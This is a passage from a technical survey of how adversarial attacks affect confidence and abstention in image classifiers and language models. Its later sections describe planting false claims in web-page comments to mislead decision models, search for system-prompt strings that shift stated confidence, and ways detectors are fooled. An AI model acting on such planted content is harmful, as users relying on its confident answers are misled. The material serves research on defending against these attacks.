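The two scores separate right from wrong answers under a condition that involves an error allowance $\xi$, a number from 0 to just below 1. If $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of the true ratio, then among answers with

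$$p_{\max} > \frac{1}{2-\xi}$$

every right answer has a rectified confidence above 50% and every wrong one has a rectified confidence below 50%. For $\xi=0.2$, the confidence must exceed 55.6% and $A(x)$ may be off by at most 0.1. Take two answers with 60% confidence, one right and one wrong. For the right one, $A(x)$ is at least 0.9, so $R(x)$ is at least 0.54. For the wrong one, the true class has at most 40%, the ratio is at most 0.67, and $R(x)$ is at most 0.46.

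The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows mostly from its assumption about $A(x)$. Under the same condition, $A(x)$ alone would separate the answers, since it is at least 0.9 for every right answer and below 0.9 for every wrong one. The theorem shows that an accurate estimate is enough, but it doesn't show that training produces one on attacked images.

For a fooled input, the true ratio is $e^{m}$, where the margin $m$ is negative. A robust model's small margins bring this ratio close to 1, which makes these errors hard to distinguish from right answers. In the example with logits of 1.3 for deer and 1.2 for frog, the ratio is 0.90. The condition on $p_{\max}$ excludes such near-ties, so the user still has to abstain on them. Pang and colleagues reported gains even against attackers who knew about the method. However, $A(x)$ is also a network output, and the guarantee no longer holds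 if an attack pushes its error past $\xi/2$.

### Robust accuracy and error ranking in 2026

To find out whether better robust training also makes abstention work better, Sournac and colleagues trained six existing methods under the same conditions. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two network sizes, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. The methods were:

- AT, plain adversarial training.
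- TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises differences between the predictions on clean and attacked versions.
- AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP, which also perturb the network's weights during training.
- IKL-AT, which uses a modified measure of the difference between predictions.
- TRADES-EMFF, which adds a component that estimates the evidence for each class.

The table shows results for the larger network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, including those for EV-AT, the researchers' method. AUGRC is multiplied by 100. The last column is the part that comes from imperfect ranking, calculated with the formula above.

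| Method | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, PGD | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack | Part due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 51.6% | 0.868 | 0.777 | 0.975 | 12.3 | 0.6 |
| AT-AWP | 53.6% | 0.851 | 0.766 | 0.966 | 11.6 | 0.9 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 0.799 | 0.776 | 0.930 | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.939 | 11.3 | 1.5 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 0.814 | 0.776 | 0.932 | 11.3 | 1.7 |
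| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 0.801 | 0.765 | 0.932 | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 0.857 | 0.791 | 0.970 | 10.7 | 0.7 |

Models with higher robust accuracy did not reliably rank errors better. IKL-AT was the most accurate under AutoAttack, but plain adversarial training ranked errors much better, both under AutoAttack and on clean images. Averaged over clean and attacked images and all four augmentations, IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%), but its AUGRC was slightly worse (8.00 against 7.85). Under PGD, the six existing methods ranked errors about equally well, so higher robust accuracy brought no clear benefit there either.

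AUROC is much higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack, probably because its standard software returns the original image when all its attacks fail. The right answers then come from unaltered images, on which the model is more confident, while the wrong ones come from attacked images. With PGD, both come from attacked images. The same difference might explain why Grabinski and colleagues report detection AUROCs of at least 0.96 under PGD, much higher than those in the PGD column here.

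A model can also have a high AUROC and still do badly at strict thresholds. With a different augmentation, Sournac and colleagues measured the share of AutoAttack images a model could answer at a risk of 5%. It was 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF, whereas perfect rankings would have allowed between 53% and 58%. All three models had AUROCs above 0.90, but enough wrong answers ranked near the top to force the threshold up.

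### Learning evidence instead of logits

EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, makes the network output an amount of evidence $e_k\geq0$ for each class. Adding 1 gives $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, and the probability of class $k$ is

$$\bar\pi_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad S=\sum_j\alpha_j$$

With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets a probability of 10%. With 90 units of evidence for frog and none for the rest, frog gets 91%. The values $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. A large total $S$ means the model is sure about the probabilities themselves.

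Training combines two losses. One fits the labels of clean images and discourages evidence for wrong classes. The other trains the network to keep the values $\log\alpha_k$ stable under the change within the attack budget that most alters them. These values act like logits, since applying softmax to them gives $\bar\pi_k$. Adding a positive constant to all of them leaves $\bar\pi_k$ unchanged, as with ordinary logits, but increases the total evidence. The second loss therefore limits changes in the total evidence as well as in the gaps between the values.

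If an attack changes each $\log\alpha_k$ by at most $r$, no class's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{2r}$. For $r=0.1$, a probability of 50% stays between 41% and 61%. The same bound holds for ordinary logits, so it isn't a reason to prefer evidence over logits. Training doesn't guarantee any particular $r$, because it uses only the changes that the attack finds.

For rejection, the paper uses the entropy of the probabilities $\bar\pi_k$. For fixed probabilities, this score does not depend on $S$, so two outputs with the same probabilities but very different amounts of evidence get the same score.

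Averaged over the augmentations and over clean and attacked images, EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.52 on CIFAR-10. The best existing method, TRADES-AWP, had 70.3% and 7.68. In the table above, EV-AT ranks errors much better than IKL-AT but is slightly less accurate under attack. It is more accurate than plain adversarial training but ranks errors no better.

Some further results reduce the advantage:

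- EV-AT also perturbs the network's weights during training. Without this, its combined AUGRC with one augmentation was 8.21, worse than the 7.93 of plain adversarial training.
- When every method used entropy as its score, EV-AT's AUGRC under a longer PGD attack was 13.1, compared with 13.4 for TRADES-AWP. Its figure for clean images rose from 2.64 to 2.85 in this test while those of the other methods stayed the same, so the main results for EV-AT seem to rely on a different score.
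- On CIFAR-100, IKL-AT had a better AUGRC under AutoAttack with three of the four augmentations.

EV-AT is therefore a good compromise between accuracy and ranking on CIFAR-10. The evidential loss contributes to this, since replacing it with cross-entropy worsened the combined AUGRC from 6.67 to 7.88. But Sournac and colleagues tested the models with PGD and AutoAttack, which search for inputs the model misclassifies and aren't designed to get the wrong answers past a rejection threshold.

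### Attacks that leave the answer alone

An attacker who knows the threshold can look for inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence, as Stutz and colleagues did when they evaluated CCAT. An attacker can also change the confidence without changing any answers.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a general attack of this kind, which makes a model less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 images, with 90% confidence on those and 60% on the rest. If the attack lowers confidence to 55% on the images the model gets right and raises it to 80% on the others, accuracy is still 80%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. But AUROC drops from 1 to 0, and a confidence threshold of 75% would accept only wrong answers.

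An attack on the confidence doesn't need to move an image across a decision boundary, so it can succeed with smaller changes than an attack on the answer. When the model is already wrong, any change that widens the logit gap helps the attacker.

Obadinma and colleagues studied two attacks on the confidence of image classifiers. An underconfidence attack narrows the difference between the top two probabilities, and an overconfidence attack pushes the top probability towards 100%. Both leave the predicted class unchanged. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends these attacks to graph neural networks, which classify items by their connections, such as accounts in a payment network. The attacker adds or removes a few connections. In the paper's hypothetical example, a fraudulent account's fraud score drops from 99% to 60%, so the system still labels it as fraud but can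 no longer act on it automatically.

They point out that an even spread across all classes is less confident than a tie between the top two. With ten classes, an even spread leaves 10% confidence, while a tie can leave 50%. Their attack therefore aims for the even spread. They also conclude that more accurate models, and models with more classes, are more vulnerable. One possible reason is how calibration error is calculated. If an attack brings every confidence close to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, without changing any answer, the expected calibration error approaches the accuracy minus $1/K$. For a model with ten classes and 90% accuracy, that is 0.80.

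Adversarial training limits how far an attacker can move the logits, and Ledda and colleagues found correspondingly limited, though not negligible, ranges of entropy in robust models. A detector added to a standard model lacks this protection. One such detector, which checked how the logits responded to noise, caught about 99% of adversarial images. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, then made the logits of attacked images resemble those of ordinary images, and the detector caught about 2% at most.

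### Is detection easier than classification?

Rejecting an attacked image seems easier than classifying it correctly, since the model needs only to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. Suppose a model with a reject option is robust up to a distance of $\epsilon$. This means that it accepts the original image and classifies it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly classifies every image within $\epsilon$ of it. One can then build a classifier that never abstains and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$:

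1. Take an input that an attacker has moved by at most $\epsilon/2$ from the original image.
2. Search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of that input for one that the model accepts.
3. Return the model's answer for the accepted image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within the search radius and the model accepts it. Any other accepted image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, so the model's answer for it is right too.

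The construction is far too slow to use. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image could take only three values, there would be more than $10^{1465}$ images to check. A gradient-based search would be faster but might miss the accepted images. A practical detector might therefore still exist, consistent with the theorem, for attacks that no practical classifier can withstand.

It is still a useful check on claims about detection. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far more robust than any researchers have built, a weak evaluation is a more likely explanation than a breakthrough. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he examined failed this check.

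CCAT's result on its training attack is plausible. Its 39.1% error on house numbers, with about 2% of clean images rejected, implies a classifier that is right on roughly 59% of images at half the attack budget. The adversarially trained network already resisted attack on 44% of images at the full budget.

### Bounds on miscalibration

Most proofs of robustness guarantee only that no allowed change alters the predicted class, which leaves the confidence unprotected. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the calibration error of medical image classifiers without retraining them. They group images by confidence, as in the calculation of expected calibration error. For group $k$ and changes of overall length at most $R$, the bound on the difference between accuracy and average confidence is

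$$C_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n_k}} + L_kR$$

Here $C_k$ is the difference on unaltered images, the square root allows for sampling error with $n_k$ images, and $L_k$ measures how steeply confidence changes with the input. For example, if $C_k=0.05$, $n_k=200$, $L_k=1$ and $R=0.1$, the bound is about 0.25. The bound applies only to images whose confidence is far enough from the group's edges that the attack cannot move them into another group.

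The bound isn't strict, because Fillioux and colleagues estimate $L_k$ from gradients at the unaltered images, and the confidence may change more steeply nearby. The sampling term also doesn't account for any fall in accuracy that the attack causes. This doesn't matter in groups with confidence above 50%, because the answer can change only where two classes tie, and no class has more than 50% there. In groups below that level, an attack could change answers while keeping the confidence within the group's range.

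With vision transformers and $R=0.1$, the CalCErt bound held in 90% to 99% of groups on eight datasets whose test images resembled the validation images. A bound obtained by measuring the calibration error on attacked validation images held in fewer than half. However, for the two smaller transformers, the CalCErt bound was off by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, which is very loose given that calibration error cannot exceed 1. The bound failed more often on three datasets with shifted test images, and with a ResNet-18 under some attacks it held in only 23% of groups. The bounds are useful as estimates, but a hospital could not yet rely on them as guarantees.

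### Sets of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction is another alternative to a single confident answer. The model returns a set of classes, chosen to contain the true class at a rate set in advance, such as 90%. The literature also calls this rate coverage, but it doesn't measure how often a model abstains.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) studies a version of split conformal prediction that computes $1-p_y$ for each image in a labelled calibration set and finds a cutoff $Q$ such that about 90% of these values are at or below it. With 999 images, $Q$ is the 900th smallest value. For a new image, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least $1-Q$, which is 20% if $Q=0.8$.

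The guarantee holds even if the model is uncalibrated or inaccurate, as long as the calibration and test images come from the same source. An attack breaks this condition by lowering the true class's probability only on the test images. Qian and Xing therefore attack the calibration images as well. The cutoff then allows for lower probabilities, and the original guarantee holds again if the test images are attacked in the same way.

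The strength of a real attack is usually unknown, so they also derived how far it can differ from the one used in calibration. If the user tolerates a deviation of $\beta$ from the target rate, the acceptable range of attack strengths has a width of approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert\, g}$$

where $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ measures how steeply the true class's probability changes with the input and $g$ is the density of that probability near the cutoff. A stronger calibration attack moves the range towards stronger attacks. Other things being equal, a model that is less sensitive to changes has a wider range, so adversarial training should help here as well.

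They tested the approach on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and handwritten digits, with a target of 90%. When they calibrated against changes of 8 brightness levels, the rate stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of nearby strengths. Calibrating at 16 levels widened that range, although the theory predicts it should only shift. Adversarially trained models produced much smaller sets than standard ones. Their explanation assumes that a model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, but in real robust models the wrong logits reflect which classes look alike.

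All these experiments used a one-step attack for training, calibration and testing. An attack that uses many steps, or that directly tries to exclude the true class from the set, could push the rate below the target. Other conformal methods try to protect against every change within a budget by adding random noise to the input or by limiting how quickly the network's output can change. Qian and Xing report that one noise-based method missed its target in preliminary tests on CIFAR-100, but they used changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, whereas the method's designers had considered changes of limited overall length.

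Prediction sets may not be very informative even when they contain the true class at the promised rate. If a model's top answer is right on only half of attacked images, its sets can reach a 90% rate only by including several classes for many of those images, and a set that lists half the classes is little more useful than an abstention.

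## Confidence on wrong answers in language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, each a word or part of one. At each step it computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A token's probability therefore measures how likely the model is to continue with that wording. It can serve as the probability that the answer is right only when a single token determines the answer, as when a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter.

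### From classes to tokens

A reply's probability can understate a model's chance of being right, because several replies can give the same answer. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it has a 50% chance of replying "Canberra", a 30% chance of "It's Canberra" and a 20% chance of "The capital is Canberra". The model is certain to be right, but its most likely reply has a probability of only 50%. Longer replies also tend to have lower probabilities, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A reply of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of 36%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), a study of reasoning models, makes the same objection to using generation probabilities as confidence.

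Token probabilities can be combined into a confidence score in different ways, which give different results. If a model writes "The total is 42" with probabilities of 99%, 98%, 99% and 40% for the four words, the average is 84%, but the probability of the number alone is 40%. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that the quality of such scores on mathematical questions depended on the tokens selected and the method of combining them.

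Multiple choice avoids most of this, but measured confidence can still depend on rescaling and option order. If the letter A has a probability of 45%, the other three letters share 15%, and the rest of the vocabulary has 40%, then rescaling over the four letters raises A to 75%. Models may also favour a letter because of its position. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, rescaled over the option letters and asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each appeared in every position.

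### Confidence in words

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, such as "90%". The model generates this figure as text, and it need not match the probability of the answer token. Like agreement among several sampled answers, stated confidence is available even when a company does not reveal token probabilities.

Stated confidence tends to cluster at a few high values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that right and wrong answers got the same values, even in models whose training explicitly rewarded calibration. The logits may still contain some of the information needed to tell them apart. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. Given five confidence labels to choose from, they nearly always favoured "very high". But the labels' probabilities differed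 between answers, and in all four models a score based on those probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the written confidence number did.

Neither stated confidence nor token probability is always better calibrated. Grimbly found that stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in African languages but not in English, and cites earlier work in which stated confidence was often better calibrated in models trained on human feedback.

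### How well token probabilities rank answers

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They took the softmax probability and the raw logit of the token that gave the answer. These are six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax probability | AUROC, maximum logit |
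|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | – |

Softmax probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the maximum logit did in 10 of the 12 models that provided both, much as in image classifiers. More accurate models generally separated them better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC, but they were not better calibrated. Most of the 14 models were clearly over-confident. Even so, 20 labelled questions were enough to choose a confidence threshold that made abstaining worthwhile when wrong answers carried a penalty.

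Question difficulty also seems to matter. Across Grimbly's seven main models (7 to 32 billion parameters), token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 on English exam questions and 0.60 on translations into 16 African languages. When Grimbly used only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared because the English AUROC was now low too.

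Because the AUROC is low, a model that kept its error rate in the African languages as low as in English could answer only 7.6% of the questions and would have to abstain on the rest. Recalibration could not raise this share because it preserved the order of the scores.

Results for newer models also depend on the task. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. On 172 Spanish medical exam questions, one of these models, Jev 1.13, had 93.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90. It gave 130 answers a probability of at least 90%, and 98.5% of those were right.

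The researchers then gave Jev 52 descriptions of patients, each with up to 18 possible diagnoses. Its accuracy fell to 50.0%, but its average probability was still 65.9%. Only 13 of its answers, a quarter of the total, passed the 90% threshold, and 11 of those (84.6%) were right. That sample is too small to give a precise figure, but a threshold that works for one task needs to be tested again before it is used for another.

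### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Earlier research found that pretrained language models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as chat assistants, are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues found that their 14 chat models were over-confident, and they conclude from this that the later training distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it. They did not test the pretrained versions of these models.

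Many reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at each question and makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model gave its final token a probability of 60% or 99.9%, so the reward doesn't encourage calibration.

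In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of the open model Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on competition mathematics. Confidence also varied less between answers and rose even on wrong ones.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, focused on the decision token, which gives the final answer. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, which applies cross-entropy to the correct answer token. The table shows the largest model's results on commonsense questions and on judging whether prompts are safe, including results for the researchers' own remedy.

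| Training | Commonsense, accuracy | Commonsense, ECE | Safety, accuracy | Safety, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 16.8% | 81.8% | 17.3% |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 6.0% | 88.1% | 3.9% |
| GRPO | 83.8% | 14.8% | 88.8% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with remedy | 82.4% | 10.6% | 88.5% | 7.1% |

The models were already over-confident before reinforcement learning, although the paper's abstract says that reinforcement learning produces extremely over-confident models. Most of their decision tokens had probabilities close to 1 before GRPO and still did afterward. Calibration error fell on the safety task, but only because accuracy rose by 7 points while confidence stayed at about 99%.

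To find out why GRPO did not help, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per question from the models before training. In about 95% to 99.9% of the attempts, depending on the model and task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only favour some attempts over others, and there were very few attempts with lower confidence for it to favour.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token therefore mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. Suppose 70% of a model's attempts conclude "safe" and 30% conclude "unsafe", and each ends with a decision token at 99.9%. A user who sees one attempt sees 99.9% either way, and would have to compare several attempts to see the model's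 uncertainty.

This also complicates the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models answered directly, without first writing out reasoning that the decision token could repeat, so their better calibration may come partly from the answer format rather than the training method.

The remedy removes the decision token from the GRPO loss and trains it with cross-entropy instead. The target is 100% for the chosen answer if the attempt was right, and an equal share for every option if it was wrong. The researchers did not simply lower the probability of wrong answers, because the model might then choose an answer that contradicted its own reasoning.

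These targets leave some over-confidence in place. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and there are $K$ options, the loss is lowest when the decision token's probability is

$$q+\frac{1-q}{K}$$

With two options and a 70% chance of being right, perfect training would produce 85% confidence. On the safety task, where the largest model was right 88.5% of the time, perfect training would leave confidence about 5.8 points too high, which could account for most of the measured 7.1%. Training toward the average success rate on similar questions would avoid this.

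The remedy lowered GRPO's calibration error for every model and dataset, by up to 8.4 points, with little change in accuracy. The reported measures do not include AUROC, so they do not show whether the models became better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

### Poisoned pages

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly, as Jev's training does. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting confidence remains reliable when someone plants false claims on a web page. They tested two versions of Jev and two other decision models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. Confidence here is the probability the model returns for its chosen action, not a raw token logit.

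The benchmark consists of 1,440 artificial web pages, each with a small calculation and two to four answer buttons. One page lists A as 2 and B as 3 and asks whether A is greater than B. The attacker can change only a comment on the page, in one of two ways:

- A false conclusion states that the verified result of "A > B" is true.
- False evidence states that A denotes −2 and B denotes −3, which would make "true" the right answer.

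| Model | Clean: accuracy, confidence | False conclusion: accuracy, confidence | False evidence: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8%, 93.0% | 36.8%, 83.4% | 36.6%, 76.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5%, 95.4% | 80.5%, 86.5% | 27.2%, 79.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 79.0%, 76.6% | 33.8%, 79.4% | 45.0%, 54.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6%, 90.4% | 43.0%, 89.3% | 40.4%, 79.0% |

All four models were well calibrated on clean pages, but false comments usually made them wrong much more often than their confidence implied. The two partial exceptions were Jev 1.14, which resisted most false conclusions, and Luna Decisions, which became much less confident when given false evidence.

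When pages contained false conclusions, raising the confidence threshold made Jev 1.13's remaining answers less accurate. On clean pages, 0.7% of the answers with at least 80% confidence were wrong. On pages with false conclusions, 75% were wrong at that threshold and 96% at a threshold of 95%. The 95% threshold kept 464 of the 910 wrong answers but only 20 of the 530 right ones. These counts imply an AUROC of at most 0.37, so confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones, as in standard image classifiers under PGD.

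Telling the models to ignore outside information helped. For Jev 1.13, it cut the attacks' success rate from 62% to 10% and brought the calibration error below 4%. But this instruction is useless when the task depends on comments, such as summarising a discussion. A milder instruction to weigh the comments against the records made false evidence more effective against three of the four models.

Reasoning helped more on a sample of 48 tasks. Luna Decisions answered 29% of the poisoned versions correctly. GPT-6 Luna, which uses the same base model but wrote about 30 tokens of reasoning, answered 83% correctly and took 1.8 seconds on average instead of 0.16. Li and colleagues did not report GPT-6 Luna's confidence, but the work on decision tokens suggests it would still be high on the remaining errors.

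### Rewritten news articles

An attacker can also mislead a model without adding false claims about the answer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three open models on classifying news articles as real or fake. The attack rewrote fake articles in the style of CNN or the *New York Times*, and real ones in the style of a tabloid. The most damaging of the four publisher combinations pushed accuracy below 50% for every model on all three datasets.

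On one dataset, LLaMA-3-8B classified 87% of the original articles correctly, with an expected calibration error of only 1.6%. Its accuracy averaged 49% across the four attacks. The paper says that confidence stayed near 0.95 in the network's upper layers, but the accuracy and calibration error it reports for the final layer imply an average confidence of at most 82%. That is only slightly below the model's confidence on the original articles, so the drop in confidence was far too small to warn of the errors.

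Writing style resembles the weak features in the artificial task described earlier because it helps distinguish real from fake news in ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse it without changing the facts. Singh and colleagues also found that sensational rewrites harmed calibration a lot and neutral ones only a little. They caution that the sensational texts might confuse the models on any task, but they did not test this.

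### Attacks on stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) first tried attacks designed only to cause wrong answers. On film reviews, these attacks reduced accuracy but lowered stated confidence by at most 5%, so stated confidence was little help in detecting the errors.

They then designed attacks to lower the stated confidence itself. One kind swaps, replaces or removes words in the question and keeps the changes that lower the stated confidence. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on general, medical and legal questions. On average, this attack lowered confidence on 42.5% of the questions, by 17.6 points where it worked. It also changed 42% of the originally right answers and 74% of the originally wrong ones. Tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B led to the same conclusions, with smaller drops of about 11 to 14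 points on the affected questions.

Another attack searches for a string of words to add to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every question. The best strings lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by 10.3 points on average and 29.5 points in the worst case. Random words related to uncertainty lowered its average confidence by 0.3 points. The attack lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by only 1.6 points, though a version with more natural wording lowered it by 6.7.

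Common defences did not solve the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt or randomly altering its characters often changed the stated confidence even without an attack, and filters missed most of the harmful prompts.

Targeted attacks can easily shift a language model's stated confidence, but some changes that should affect it barely do. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted the most important words from a question one by one, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone.

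### Language models trained for robustness

No published study appears to have measured whether robust training lowers a language model's confidence in its wrong answers, as it does in image classifiers. Research on adversarially trained language models mostly concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. For example, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports how often attacks succeed, how often the model refuses harmless requests and how well it performs on general knowledge tests. The "calibration" in its title refers to an adjustment that reduces unnecessary refusals, not to confidence.

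The closest evidence comes from the film-review classifiers of Raina and colleagues. The classifiers' average confidence on attacked texts did not fall after adversarial training, but that average includes both correct and incorrect answers.

There is little reason to expect jailbreak training to have the same effect as adversarial training on images, because it teaches a model to refuse certain requests and does not directly penalise confident wrong answers to factual questions. Training a decision model on poisoned pages, with the correct answers as targets, would be a closer equivalent. Cross-entropy would then penalise confident errors, and the model's confidence on its remaining mistakes could be compared with that of an otherwise identical model trained only on clean pages.
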